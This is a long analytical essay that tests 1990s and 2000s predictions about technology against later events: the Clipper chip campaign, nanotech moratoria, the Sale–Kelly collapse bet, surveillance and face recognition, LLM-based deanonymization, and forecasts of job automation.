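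Brown and Duguid's argument about the machines themselves was weaker. They thought an "inability to learn in any significant way" would keep robots from having common sense for a long time, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. This was a fair description of 2001, but as a forecast it repeated the mistake they had criticized in Joy of projecting the present forward. Programs that learn from data now dominate AI and converse fluently. Brown and Duguid's argument about institutions doesn't depend on this forecast and has to be judged separately.

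They also suggested that warnings such as Joy's can prevent the disasters they predict, because society hears them and acts. Their example was Thomas Malthus, who argued in the eighteenth century that population would outrun food. But their own longer reply attributes the escape from that outcome to better farming and to city life that made large families less necessary. Neither was a response to Malthus. They added that his warning did harm by helping to justify the repressive Poor Laws. A failed prediction of disaster should therefore count as a useful warning only if there is evidence that somebody acted on it.

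Nuclear power and modified crops were easy to restrain. A reactor sits in one place, needs a license and can fail in ways that everyone notices. A shopper can refuse modified corn and lose almost nothing. Even so, the restraints on crops worked only in some places. By Joy's figures, more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained spliced genes in 2000, and farmers have since planted several times as much land with modified crops.

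Institutions can also speed up a technology's adoption. Brown and Duguid mention that many countries adopted nuclear power mainly because others had. In Weizenbaum's article, armies willingly bought programs that nobody could explain, and lenders made borrowers care about their credit scores. Belief can have the same effect, as Fisher and Severini argued about superhuman machines. An official who thinks a technology is inevitable has little reason to try to slow it down, which is partly why Brown and Duguid objected to Joy's gloom.

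Judging by these few cases, institutions tend to slow a technology when they can easily refuse it or will take the blame if it fails. They tend to speed it up when somebody else bears the risk and they either expect to gain or fear falling behind. The reply to Joy is therefore fairly convincing about dangerous laboratories and unpopular products, but much less so about gradual drift into dependence on machines. Unlike a nuclear plant, decision-making software gives protesters no site to picket, its failures are scattered and hard to trace, and the agencies, banks and hospitals that might slow it down are also its customers.

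## The activists: dangerous machines can be stopped by law and protest

Brown and Duguid thought Joy had overlooked the protesters and regulators who slow technology down, and the activists were trying to fill that role. Unlike Kaczynski, they seldom blamed technology as a whole. They thought that the harm came from particular owners putting particular machines to bad uses, that it was at most a few years away, and that public pressure could prevent it. Privacy campaigners later took the same approach to face recognition, as did arms-control groups to killer robots. Activists' warnings are easier to check than most because they usually named the agency or company that worried them.

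### Software that must work the first time

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 among computer researchers in California who feared nuclear war. Most of its campaign on military software came before 1990, but it shaped later arguments about machines and weapons. The group mainly campaigned against two programs announced in 1983. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative funded AI to drive vehicles, assist pilots and help commanders run battles. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. A missile attack would leave only minutes to respond, so software would have to make many of the decisions. CPSR opposed leaving such decisions to software that nobody could show to be reliable.

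Programmers normally find and fix their mistakes by running a program in real conditions. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test, so the missile shield would have to work the first time. A program can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong because they forgot something. Brian Cantwell Smith, one of CPSR's founders, gave the example of an American warning system in Greenland that reported a huge Soviet attack in October 1960. Its radar had detected the rising moon. Officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, a fact the system could not use.

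The United States never built Reagan's missile shield, and the Clinton administration closed the program in 1993 in favor of smaller missile defenses. CPSR deserves only a little of the credit, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and many of the planned weapons had proved too difficult to build. Nobody deployed the software, so the warning that it would fail remains untested.

### The Clipper chip

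CPSR had meanwhile turned to privacy, and in the 1990s it helped lead the fight against the Clipper chip. The White House announced the chip on April 16, 1993, as a way to give the public strong encryption without shutting out the police. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe how it was supposed to work:

1. A telephone containing the chip would scramble calls with Skipjack, a secret code from the National Security Agency (NSA).
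2. Each chip had its own key. The government would keep a copy in two halves, one at its standards agency and the other at the Treasury.
3. The chip would attach a block of data to each call, which investigators could use to find the right key.
4. With legal authorization, they could obtain both halves and listen.

The arrangement, called key escrow, involved a small amount of machine autonomy, since every phone would automatically make its calls accessible to a wiretap without anyone first deciding that the caller was suspicious. The government called the chip voluntary but planned to buy so many devices that the rest of the market would adopt it.

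The standards agency asked for public comments and received 320, two of them favorable. In January 1994, Rotenberg, Martin and colleagues (1994) asked the White House to withdraw the plan, arguing that even a voluntary standard would weaken privacy and slow innovation. The signers included several inventors of modern cryptography. CPSR then circulated the letter online as a petition. Its press release, *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), reported more than 47,000 signatures and cited a poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

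The government had already adopted the technology as a federal standard in February. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. A receiving chip checked that the block of data looked valid before unscrambling a call, but the check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try random blocks until one passed and make a call that the government's keys would not open. Kehl and colleagues call this the final death blow for the chip.

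But officials kept trying to save key escrow. They proposed versions for software, then offered to let private companies hold the keys. In 1996 they offered to relax export limits for companies that promised to build such systems. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on the idea, and more than forty others joined. The government gave up on key escrow around the end of 1997, and in 1999 it dropped nearly all limits on exporting encryption in retail products.

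To find out why the policy failed, Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people from both sides, including the NSA's former top lawyer and a co-chair of the White House's encryption committee. Most of them gave industry the most credit. Microsoft and others had argued that foreigners would not buy American products if the American government held the keys, and their argument grew stronger in 1997 when European officials rejected key escrow. One former NSA official disagreed and credited court rulings and public anger over privacy. The interviews are not conclusive, because all eleven people were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and had reputations to protect. But the timing supports the majority, because the policy lasted about three years after the petition and Blaze's discovery.

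The campaigners therefore had less power than the result suggests. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, said that privacy groups were formidable together with Silicon Valley but much less so alone. In *Antisurveillance*, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin (1998) argued that privacy laws gave "only an illusion of protection", because governments do much of the watching themselves and few powerful groups gain from protecting ordinary people's privacy. Martin preferred to disrupt surveillance directly, for example by corrupting databases, and eventually to replace the institutions that needed it. The campaigners got the result they wanted in the Clipper fight, but this fits Martin's reasoning, because in this case some very powerful companies did stand to gain from privacy.

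### A moratorium on nanotechnology

The ETC Group, a small Canadian organization, campaigned against genetically modified crops before it turned to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *The Big Down* (2003), the group called on companies to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also called on researchers to stop work on molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom, even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it. The group also wanted an international convention to evaluate new technologies.

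ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) pointed out that only four of the report's 80 pages concerned molecular manufacturing, although the press mostly treated it as a warning about grey goo, the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. The group was at least as worried about who would own the technology. It argued that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance had enriched a few people and made many others poorer, at least for the first generations, and that control over matter at the nanoscale could create monopolies in every industry at once. Its most immediate complaint was that sunscreens containing nanoparticles, some of them for babies, were already on sale, and that regulators did not test the particles if they had approved the same substance in larger pieces.

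Nanotechnology officials called the recommendations misguided. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took the dangers of molecular manufacturing seriously, objected that a worldwide ban would push research underground and create a black market, according to Nanotechnology Now. This is a serious objection to banning research, but it hardly applies to sunscreen, which companies have to sell openly.

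No government adopted the general moratorium, but the complaint about testing had more success. In 2009 the European Union passed a cosmetics law that requires companies to label nanomaterials and to notify regulators before selling many products that contain them. Many others were raising the concern by then, but the ETC Group had identified the gap in the rules early.

### The bet on collapse

Kirkpatrick Sale, known for taking a sledgehammer to a computer, was a neo-Luddite, a term that comes from the English workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s. He thought people should resist new technology, and that if resistance failed, industrial civilization would collapse from its own excesses. In his 1995 history of the Luddites, he expected the collapse within "a few decades". Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, disliked the book and came to interview him.

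Kelly pressed Sale for a date for the collapse. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale recalled that he had never thought about one and "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar and seemed far away. He then named three signs of collapse, which Elon University preserves in its database. The dollar, yen and mark would become worthless, in a depression far worse than that of the 1930s. The poor would rise up against the rich, within countries and between them. Environmental damage would be so severe that, for example, the ozone hole would make Australia unlivable and new diseases would do the same to much of Africa.

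Kelly pulled out a check for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters", namely a collapse of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large environmental disasters. Sale wrote a check too, reasoning that if he was right, nobody would be collecting bets in 2020, and that if he was wrong, a dollar still wouldn't be worth much by then. A pessimist who wins any bet on collapse is paid in money that the prediction says will be worthless, so a willingness to bet shows little about the pessimist's confidence.

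William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the checks and gave his decision on December 31, 2020. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, printed it in full. Patrick scored the contest in rounds:

- **Environment: Sale.** Fires, floods, melting ice, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record put the world at least "close to" a global disaster.
- **Economy: Kelly.** Even in a pandemic, the leading currencies were sound and the American stock market had recently reached a record. Sale was "way off".
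- **War between rich and poor: a toss-up, with an edge to Sale.** Growth in China and India counted against him. On the other side, Patrick put terrorism, the long wars that followed it, riots and armed political protest.

Sale was slightly ahead on points. But Patrick followed the exact words of the bet, and "convergence" meant that all three disasters had to come together. One of them was not close to happening, so the world could not be close to a convergence. Kelly won, though Patrick called it "a squeaker".

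The ruling was fair, and if anything generous to Sale. In Kelly's version of the bet, as given in the 2002 article *A Brief History of Betting on the Future*, the environmental condition had grown to problems that "render whole continents unlivable". Sale would have lost the first round as well on that wording. The third round also depends on treating terrorism and American political unrest as a war of the poor against the rich. Sale had expected economic collapse to set off the uprising, so when the economy held up, his explanation for the second disaster failed too.

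Sale did not accept the result at first. Dave Karpf, a former environmental activist who studies politics and the internet, reports in *the two bets* that Sale took a year to admit defeat and then agreed to send a check to the Long Now Foundation, a charity Kelly is involved in. Sale did not take up Kelly's offer of a second, double-or-nothing bet on the state of the world in 2045.

Karpf prefers to judge the bet more charitably, by whether the world moved toward Sale's pessimism or Kelly's optimism. Karpf thinks it moved toward Sale's, with more inequality, less stability and worse environmental disasters. Kelly replies that the poor became less poor over the same years. The charitable reading is a good test of Kelly, whose side of the bet required only that civilization survive, but it is too kind to Sale, who had predicted collapse, not just decline. Neither reading provides much evidence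 about computers, the machines Sale had smashed. Patrick noted that even the environmental damage had far more to do with older industrial technology.

### When a warning prevents the harm

Brown and Duguid's point that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, and so look false afterward, is relevant to Sale's ozone example. Karpf points out that governments responded to the discovery of the ozone hole with a treaty that worked, so the people who raised the alarm weren't necessarily wrong. But anyone can use this excuse when a disaster they predicted doesn't happen. It doesn't work for Sale's ozone prediction, because governments signed the treaty in 1987, eight years before he predicted that Australia would become unlivable.

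To tell a prevented harm from one that was never coming, it helps to ask whether the capability existed, whether someone intended to use it, and whether the intervention came before the threat had faded for some other reason. When the ETC Group warned about molecular manufacturing, nobody had a machine that could do it, so its campaign cannot have prevented a grey goo disaster.

The Clipper chip is a much stronger example because the wiretapping capability existed. The government had working chips and a federal standard, and AT&T had agreed to put the chip in a telephone. Blaze's discovery weakens the example somewhat, because a skilled criminal could have avoided the wiretap, but most callers would not have known how.

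Intent is harder to establish, because the White House always described the chip as voluntary. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the FBI argued for prohibiting encryption that the police could not read in real time. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes further documents, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, in which the FBI said that Clipper-type encryption must be mandatory. EPIC grew out of CPSR's campaign and was hardly neutral, but the documents were the FBI's own. They show that an influential agency wanted a mandate, though not that the president had agreed to one.

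The order of events also fits, since opponents organized within weeks of the announcement, and the government gave up key escrow before any law required it, while the FBI was still interested. So the campaigners and companies prevented a telephone network in which the government held a key to most private calls.

The test gives no clear answer on the larger fear, that officials would abuse the keys. The plan required legal authorization for each wiretap, and the documents do not show that anyone meant to ignore this requirement. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, warned the Senate in 1996 that some future government could use such a system to watch everyone who opposed it, but nobody can say whether such a government would have come to power.

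The NSA also kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a long-running effort to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have put more money into secret methods because it had lost the public argument in the 1990s.

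## Surveillance

The fight over the Clipper chip was about the government listening to private calls, and many people in the 1990s expected surveillance to take that form, with one powerful state watching everyone. Others thought ordinary organizations would do most of it by keeping records on their customers, workers and claimants. Cypherpunk programmers expected encryption to defeat both kinds of surveillance. The disagreement mattered in practice because limits on the police don't restrict credit bureaus.

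### Records instead of watchers

In 1988 Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems researcher, used the word "dataveillance" for the systematic use of personal records to monitor people, and he developed the idea through the 1990s. Clarke distinguished between checking one suspect's records and searching everybody's records to find suspects. Computers had made it cheap to search everybody's records. Separate systems were enough, without a central database, if they were connected and identified people in the same way. Clarke warned that officials would combine records collected for different purposes, and that people would then have to prove themselves innocent of whatever was inferred from them.

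This happened in Clarke's own country. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now called Robodebt, that compared benefit claims with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only yearly income, so the program divided it evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The program spread the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person seemed to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Claimants had to disprove the debt. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Clarke was right about the mechanism, who would use it and the harm it would do. But he gave no date, and governments were already matching records when he wrote, so he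 was partly describing the present.

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, focused on what organizations did with people once they had records on them. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), he argued that they identify people, put them in categories and estimate what each is worth. Promising customers get good offers, and the rest get worse terms or nothing. Gandy expected this to hurt poor and Black Americans. Cohen later argued similarly, in *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure*, that the word "surveillance" suggests passive observation and hides "the active production of categories, narratives, and norms".

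The sorting Gandy described materialized, and lenders, insurers and advertisers all use it. Gandy's claim about its harm materialized in part. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of using race and other protected traits to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing and changed its system. Cases like this show that the sorting can discriminate, but they do not show how much of the gap in housing or credit it causes, because older kinds of discrimination produce the same gap.

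### Capture

Philip Agre, a computer scientist at the University of California, explained why so much of life had become recordable in the first place. His 1994 essay, *Surveillance and capture*, contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one comes from experience of secret police and imagines somebody watching. In the other, which he called capture, an organization rearranges an activity so that computers can track it as it happens. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divided the process into five stages, using a library as the example. For a delivery driver, they would look like this:

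1. **Analysis.** An analyst reduces the job to standard things (vans, parcels, addresses) and standard actions (load, arrive, scan, hand over).
2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes rules for which sequences of actions are allowed. A driver cannot hand over a parcel before loading it, for example. Agre called these rules a "grammar of action".
3. **Imposition.** The company makes drivers work in those steps.
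4. **Instrumentation.** A scanner and a phone record each step.
5. **Elaboration.** The company uses the records to bill customers, plan routes, compare drivers and perhaps dismiss the slow ones.

By the third stage, the job itself has changed. A driver may know that a customer likes parcels left with the woman at number 12, but if the app has no button for that, the driver must either ignore the customer's wishes or enter something false. Agre expected people to balk at the extra work, use such systems superficially and fight over who controlled the records. But he also says that people subject to capture can still perform "an infinite variety of sequences of action" as long as they use the prescribed units, in a passage that *How platforms shape the parameters of agency* (Carrigan, 2023) takes from the writer Ben Tarnoff. Tarnoff thinks this explains why social media feel so free, although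 the company has designed every button.

The predicted mechanism now exists, and so does the predicted actor, an employer or platform with no need for secrecy. Woodcock (2020), in *The algorithmic panopticon at Deliveroo*, describes a food-delivery company that uses digital surveillance to measure and control its riders. Newlands (2021), in *Algorithmic Surveillance in the Gig Economy*, points out that such workers are now often observed by an algorithm, which doesn't account for the physical conditions they face. Trucking companies were already tracking their trucks by radio when Agre discussed them in a 1994 newsletter that Elon University preserves, so his contribution was to see that the same method would work almost anywhere.

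Agre was less accurate about the limits of the method. He thought a computer could not follow most human activity unless people first agreed to structure it. A system that tried to guess when a meeting had moved to the next agenda item, he wrote, would "probably fail annoyingly". He left open whether AI might do better, and it now does. Language models summarize ordinary meetings, and cameras in delivery vans can flag a driver who yawns or looks at a phone. Messy, unplanned work used to be hard to monitor, which gave workers some accidental privacy that they are now losing.

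### Encryption and the Snowden documents

The cypherpunks began meeting and writing to each other in 1992. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. He argued that no government or company would grant it out of kindness, so programmers had to write the software to protect it themselves. Timothy May went further and predicted that encryption and untraceable digital money would stop governments from controlling or taxing trade.

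Billions of people now use the software, but May's prediction did not come true. Governments still collect taxes, and even Bitcoin, which grew out of cypherpunk ideas, has helped them trace money because it keeps a permanent public record of payments. In 2022 American investigators followed that record to bitcoin worth $3.6 billion, stolen from an exchange six years earlier.

The best evidence on the wider dispute comes from the NSA documents that Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked in 2013. One was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day, including who had called whom and for how long. Others described how the agency obtained emails and files from Google, Facebook and other companies, and tapped the cables that carry internet traffic.

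The all-seeing state and the many record-keepers were partly the same thing, because the NSA could see so much only by using data that companies had collected. Clarke's idea of connected databases fits this better than Big Brother does. The surveillance was also less useful than its defenders suggested. In 2014 the government's privacy board could not find one terrorism investigation in which the bulk phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and Congress ended it the following year.

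China has come closer to the all-seeing state. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) reported that the authorities were joining phone scanners, face-recognition cameras and databases of faces and fingerprints into one system. Human Rights Watch found that police software in the western region of Xinjiang combined such records to pick out people for investigation, and that the police sent some of them to detention camps. The Orwellian fear therefore came true in part. The United States had much of the same technology, but the severe harm came in China, where courts and newspapers could not restrain the police.

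Snowden said that strong encryption still worked when people used it properly, which supports Hughes's trust in the mathematics. But he also said that spies could often get around it by breaking into the device at either end. Encryption also can't protect information that people cannot keep to themselves, such as their faces. Santa Clara University's *You Cannot Encrypt Your Face* reports that over half of American adults are in a police face-recognition network simply because they have a driver's license.

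### The first face-recognition trials

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl without telling anyone and compared the faces with a database of mug shots. *Face Recognition Technology* (Bowyer, 2004) reports that the software flagged about 20 of the 100,000 spectators as possible matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that the police had claimed to be checking for terrorists but had identified only pickpockets and ticket scalpers. Some transhumanists did not share the concern. Russo (2001), in *On January 28th, Criminals No Longer Another Face in the Tampa Stadium Crowd*, asked on one of their mailing lists how the system differed from a small town where the police know the troublemakers. Bowyer's article suggests that the difference is scale, since software can check larger crowds than any police force could check by eye.

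That June, the Tampa police connected the software to cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district. Stanley and Steinhardt (2002) obtained the operators' logs for the ACLU and reported in *Drawing a Blank* that the system raised 14 alarms on four days in July. All were false, and two confused a man with a woman. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, so on one Friday they captured only 457 faces in a district that typically drew 125,000 visitors. The rules also let officers add people to the database who were not wanted for anything but might have "valuable intelligence". Krause reported in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System* that the police stopped using the system in August 2001 and formally dropped it two years later, after it had produced no arrests or correct identifications.

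Other trials had better results, but the software still missed many of the people it was meant to recognize. At Palm Beach airport, it recognized volunteers in 455 of 958 images, or 47%, and raised two or three false alarms an hour. EPIC reports that the software at Boston's Logan airport caught volunteers posing as terrorists 153 times and missed them 96 times.

Bowyer noticed that the ACLU, in campaigning against these systems, argued both that face recognition didn't work and that it seriously threatened privacy, claims that are hard to reconcile. He allowed that the software might improve enough to be both useful and dangerous. Agre gave a better answer in his essay "Your Face Is Not a Bar Code", first published in 2001. He argued that the systems would work well enough to track people but would still accuse the wrong ones, and that different organizations could link their cameras to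 follow someone from place to place. He wanted the law to forbid automatic face recognition in public places, and in a passage that Ban the Cams' *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* (2019) reprints, he urged people to decide "before the practice becomes entrenched and people start getting hurt".

Introna and Wood (2004), in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, asked who would get hurt. Manufacturers said their software treated all races equally, and even Gary Marx had thought that automated surveillance might remove discrimination. But in tests of one common method, the software recognized Asian and Black faces more easily than white ones. Introna and Wood suggested that it compared each face with a standard template, from which minority faces differed most. They expected the following sequence:

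1. False alarms annoy the operators, who make the system stricter.
2. The remaining alarms fall more often on the people whom the software finds easiest to recognize.
3. Operators trust those alarms more, because they know the system is strict.
4. Innocent members of minorities therefore face more questioning, and the officers' existing prejudices make it worse.

The only support for this was an anecdote from Fresno airport in California, where the software raised about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. It flagged a man who looked as if he might be Middle Eastern. The FBI detained him, and he missed his flight.

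### Face recognition after deep learning

Some critics argued that face recognition did not work well, which stopped being true as the software improved. After German police abandoned a trial at Mainz railway station, where the system had found only 30% to 60% of its targets, the ACLU wrote that face recognition "may never be good enough for this kind of application". Introna and Wood also thought it might only ever be of limited use on its own.

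In a US government test in 2002, the best system identified 73% of people from a database of 37,437. Then researchers began to use deep learning. By 2014, Facebook's software could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 97.25% of the time, almost matching the human score of 97.53%, according to Schneier's *Automatic Face-Recognition Software Getting Better*. In 2018, the US standards agency, NIST, reported that the best program failed in only 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs. The two government tests differed, but differences in method could not account for such an improvement.

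Joseph Atick, whose company had supplied Tampa's software, offered after the September 2001 attacks to turn the country's cameras into "a national shield". He changed his mind as the software improved. In The New York Times' *Never Forgetting a Face* (2014), he worried that face matching could end up "robbing everyone of their anonymity".

Police in London now routinely use face recognition to make arrests, which police in Tampa could not do. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. The force counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but a British laboratory found much stronger evidence of it in the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. Its results, published in December 2025, show how often the software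 suggested somebody when the right person was not in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias, but they reversed the order after officers complained that they were getting fewer leads.

Introna and Wood therefore predicted the harm but were largely wrong about how it would happen. Many programs mistake one minority face for another, often because developers trained them on too few examples, whereas Introna and Wood expected those faces to stand out. The police also kept the looser setting because it produced more suspects, which is the opposite of what the first step of the sequence predicts.

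The prediction about the third step, misplaced trust, has proved the most accurate. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he had not committed. Software had matched his old license photograph to a blurry shop video. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after such matches, and found that many police departments had made arrests without other evidence linking the suspect to the crime. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone's location records helped clear him. The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

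Agre's warning that people would get hurt has come true, though he set no date for it. Face recognition has also become entrenched. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that federal immigration agents had used a face-recognition phone app more than 100,000 times. Some governments have adopted the remedy he wanted. San Francisco banned city agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and since February 2025 European Union law has forbidden most live face recognition by police in public, with exceptions for serious crimes. The feared network of linked cameras that tracks everyone from one camera to the next exists only in part, mainly in China.

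### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought it was pointless to oppose the cameras. *Borders U.K. Uses Face-Recognition Technology to Monitor Customers*, a message on the cypherpunks' mailing list, summarized his reasoning that cameras and image processing were getting cheaper so fast that even a slight benefit would soon justify installing them. The same message reported that the bookshop had backed down under public pressure. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every street, one where only the police see the pictures and another where every citizen can see them and can also look in on the police. He preferred the second, arguing that secrecy mostly protects the powerful.

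Rob Kling, a professor at the University of California at Irvine, had raised a similar issue about office badges that reveal where each employee is. In a 1994 article in Elon University's archive, he warned that some workplaces might become "electronic cages" if the tracking ran in only one direction and workers could not refuse it.

The cheap cameras Brin expected arrived, but the mutual watching he proposed mostly did not, although phones let the public film the police. In 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd, and the video contradicted the department's first account and helped to convict the officer. But citizens still cannot look through police cameras whenever they like, and many of the immigration agents who scanned people's faces in 2025 wore masks. Brin had presented mutual watching as a choice, not a forecast, so its absence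 counts against his proposal more than his foresight. He gave too little weight to what happens after the watching. A police officer who sees something suspicious can stop the person, while a citizen who sees an officer misbehave has to persuade a prosecutor or a court to act.

### Records that nobody had time to read

For most of history, staff costs limited surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, and still could not read everything they gathered. Computers made it cheap to search for a name or a number, but a person still had to read a letter to understand it.

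Language models remove much of that limit. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The models often relied on incidental details, such as a remark about a local traffic junction. Data is plentiful too, since American intelligence agencies buy location data and other records from commercial brokers, as they acknowledged in a report released in 2023. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of the uses the AI company Anthropic tried to rule out in its dispute with the Pentagon.

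These experiments show what the models can do, not that any agency is doing it to a whole population. But they weaken one of the cypherpunks' main defenses, the use of false names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to connect pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts held by the same person. In the best case, the models found 68% of the correct matches, and nine out of ten of their answers were right. The best older method found almost none. Clarke had thought that separate databases had to identify people in the same way before anyone could combine them, but a model that can recognize someone from their opinions, hometown and hobbies doesn't need a shared identifier.

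## Jobs

Software now records almost every step of a delivery driver's work, but the company still needs the driver. Several writers of the 1990s and 2000s expected that machines would also replace the workers. Kaczynski's fear that an elite would have no use for the rest of the population depended on that prediction coming true.

### The predictions

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who campaigned on technology, made the best-known prediction of job losses. In *The End of Work* (1995), he predicted that secretaries, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers would disappear almost entirely. In Harris's *Jeremy Rifkin*, an interview from shortly after the 1996 American election, he said that anyone in such a job would probably lose it within five years, and that the blue-collar factory worker would be virtually extinct worldwide by 2020.

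Rifkin knew that machines had destroyed jobs before without causing lasting unemployment, and he argued that this was because another sector had been growing each time. Farm workers found jobs in Henry Ford's car plants, and factory workers later retrained for offices. But he thought computers were now automating farms, factories and offices at once, and the one growing sector, knowledge work, needed only small, highly trained staffs. New products would not help much, because companies would make them in "near-workerless factories" (quoted by Elon University). He wanted a shorter working week and public money for people who worked in charities and community groups.

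Vinge expected "true technological unemployment" only as machines approached human intelligence, whereas Rifkin thought the machines of 1995 were already good enough to replace most workers. In Vinge's account, productive work would be left to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". By his dates for the Singularity, this unemployment should appear by 2030 at the latest.

The economist Robin Hanson was more worried about wages than unemployment. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that people learn to copy a working human brain into a computer before they learn to write an equally intelligent program. He called such a copy an upload and took a contract lawyer as his example:

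1. An uploaded lawyer can make a copy of herself, already trained, for the price of the hardware.
2. The copy can borrow that money and repay it from her earnings.
3. She will agree to be copied as long as the copy's wages, after the loan, would make life worth living.
4. If even a few lawyers reason this way, copies multiply until pay falls to about the lowest wage that any one of them will accept.
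5. Most other contract lawyers then lose their work, although there are more contract lawyers than ever.

Hanson gave no date, and he thought total wealth would rise enough for everyone to gain if people shared it. His argument doesn't really depend on brain scans. If a program of any kind can do a lawyer's work, anyone can run another copy, and the price of that work will fall toward the cost of electricity and chips.

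Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, gave the most detailed timetable. His 2003 series *Robotic Nation* began with an ordering kiosk at McDonald's. He expected automated checkouts to eliminate five million retail jobs in the fifteen years after 2001, and thought airlines might replace pilots as early as 2015. He predicted that humanoid robots costing about $10,000 would enter fast-food restaurants around 2030, and that more than half of American workers would be unemployed by 2055. Brain thought the main obstacle was vision, because robots couldn't clean a bathroom or stock a shelf without recognizing what was in front of them. Once researchers solved that problem, he expected tens of millions of jobs to disappear within two or three decades.

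### The economists' reply

The usual answer was that automation also creates work. A machine that lowers the price of something can increase demand for it, customers spend what they save on other things, and new technology brings new tasks. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Techdirt's *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?* (2003) made the same argument against Brain, and compared the worry to the failed prediction of a "paperless office", since offices went on to use more paper than ever.

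Earlier false alarms also supported the economists. According to The New York Review of Books, President Roosevelt warned in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb the workers displaced by machines. The economy did reabsorb them, but it took government spending on World War II to complete the recovery, so the new jobs did not appear automatically.

Brain answered the claim that new jobs would appear by asking what they would be and why the economy wasn't already creating them. These questions seemed strong in 2003, when American employment was still falling two years after a recession. But employment soon recovered, and nobody in 1940 could have listed the jobs of 2018 either. Brain's better answer was that a sufficiently capable robot could do the new jobs too. New tasks therefore protect workers only while people remain better or cheaper at some of them.

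Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how machines can both help workers and compete with them. A computer that keeps an accountant's books makes her advice more valuable, because she can serve more clients, but one that also gives the advice competes with her. Wages therefore rise at first as machines improve, but can later fall as fast as the price of computers. On this view, a century of rising wages is poor evidence about what happens once machines can do most jobs.

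### Which jobs should go first

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has made animals extremely good at perceiving and moving, while abstract reasoning is a recent skill that people perform slowly and badly. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy only because the brain does much of the work unconsciously.

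If Moravec was right, a job's status is a poor guide to how safe it is from automation. The psychologist Steven Pinker drew this conclusion in *The Language Instinct* (1994), predicting that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. Rifkin similarly told Harris that much of what architects, lawyers and doctors do would come down to "zeros and ones", but that no technology of the twenty-first century could take charge of 30 children in a daycare center.

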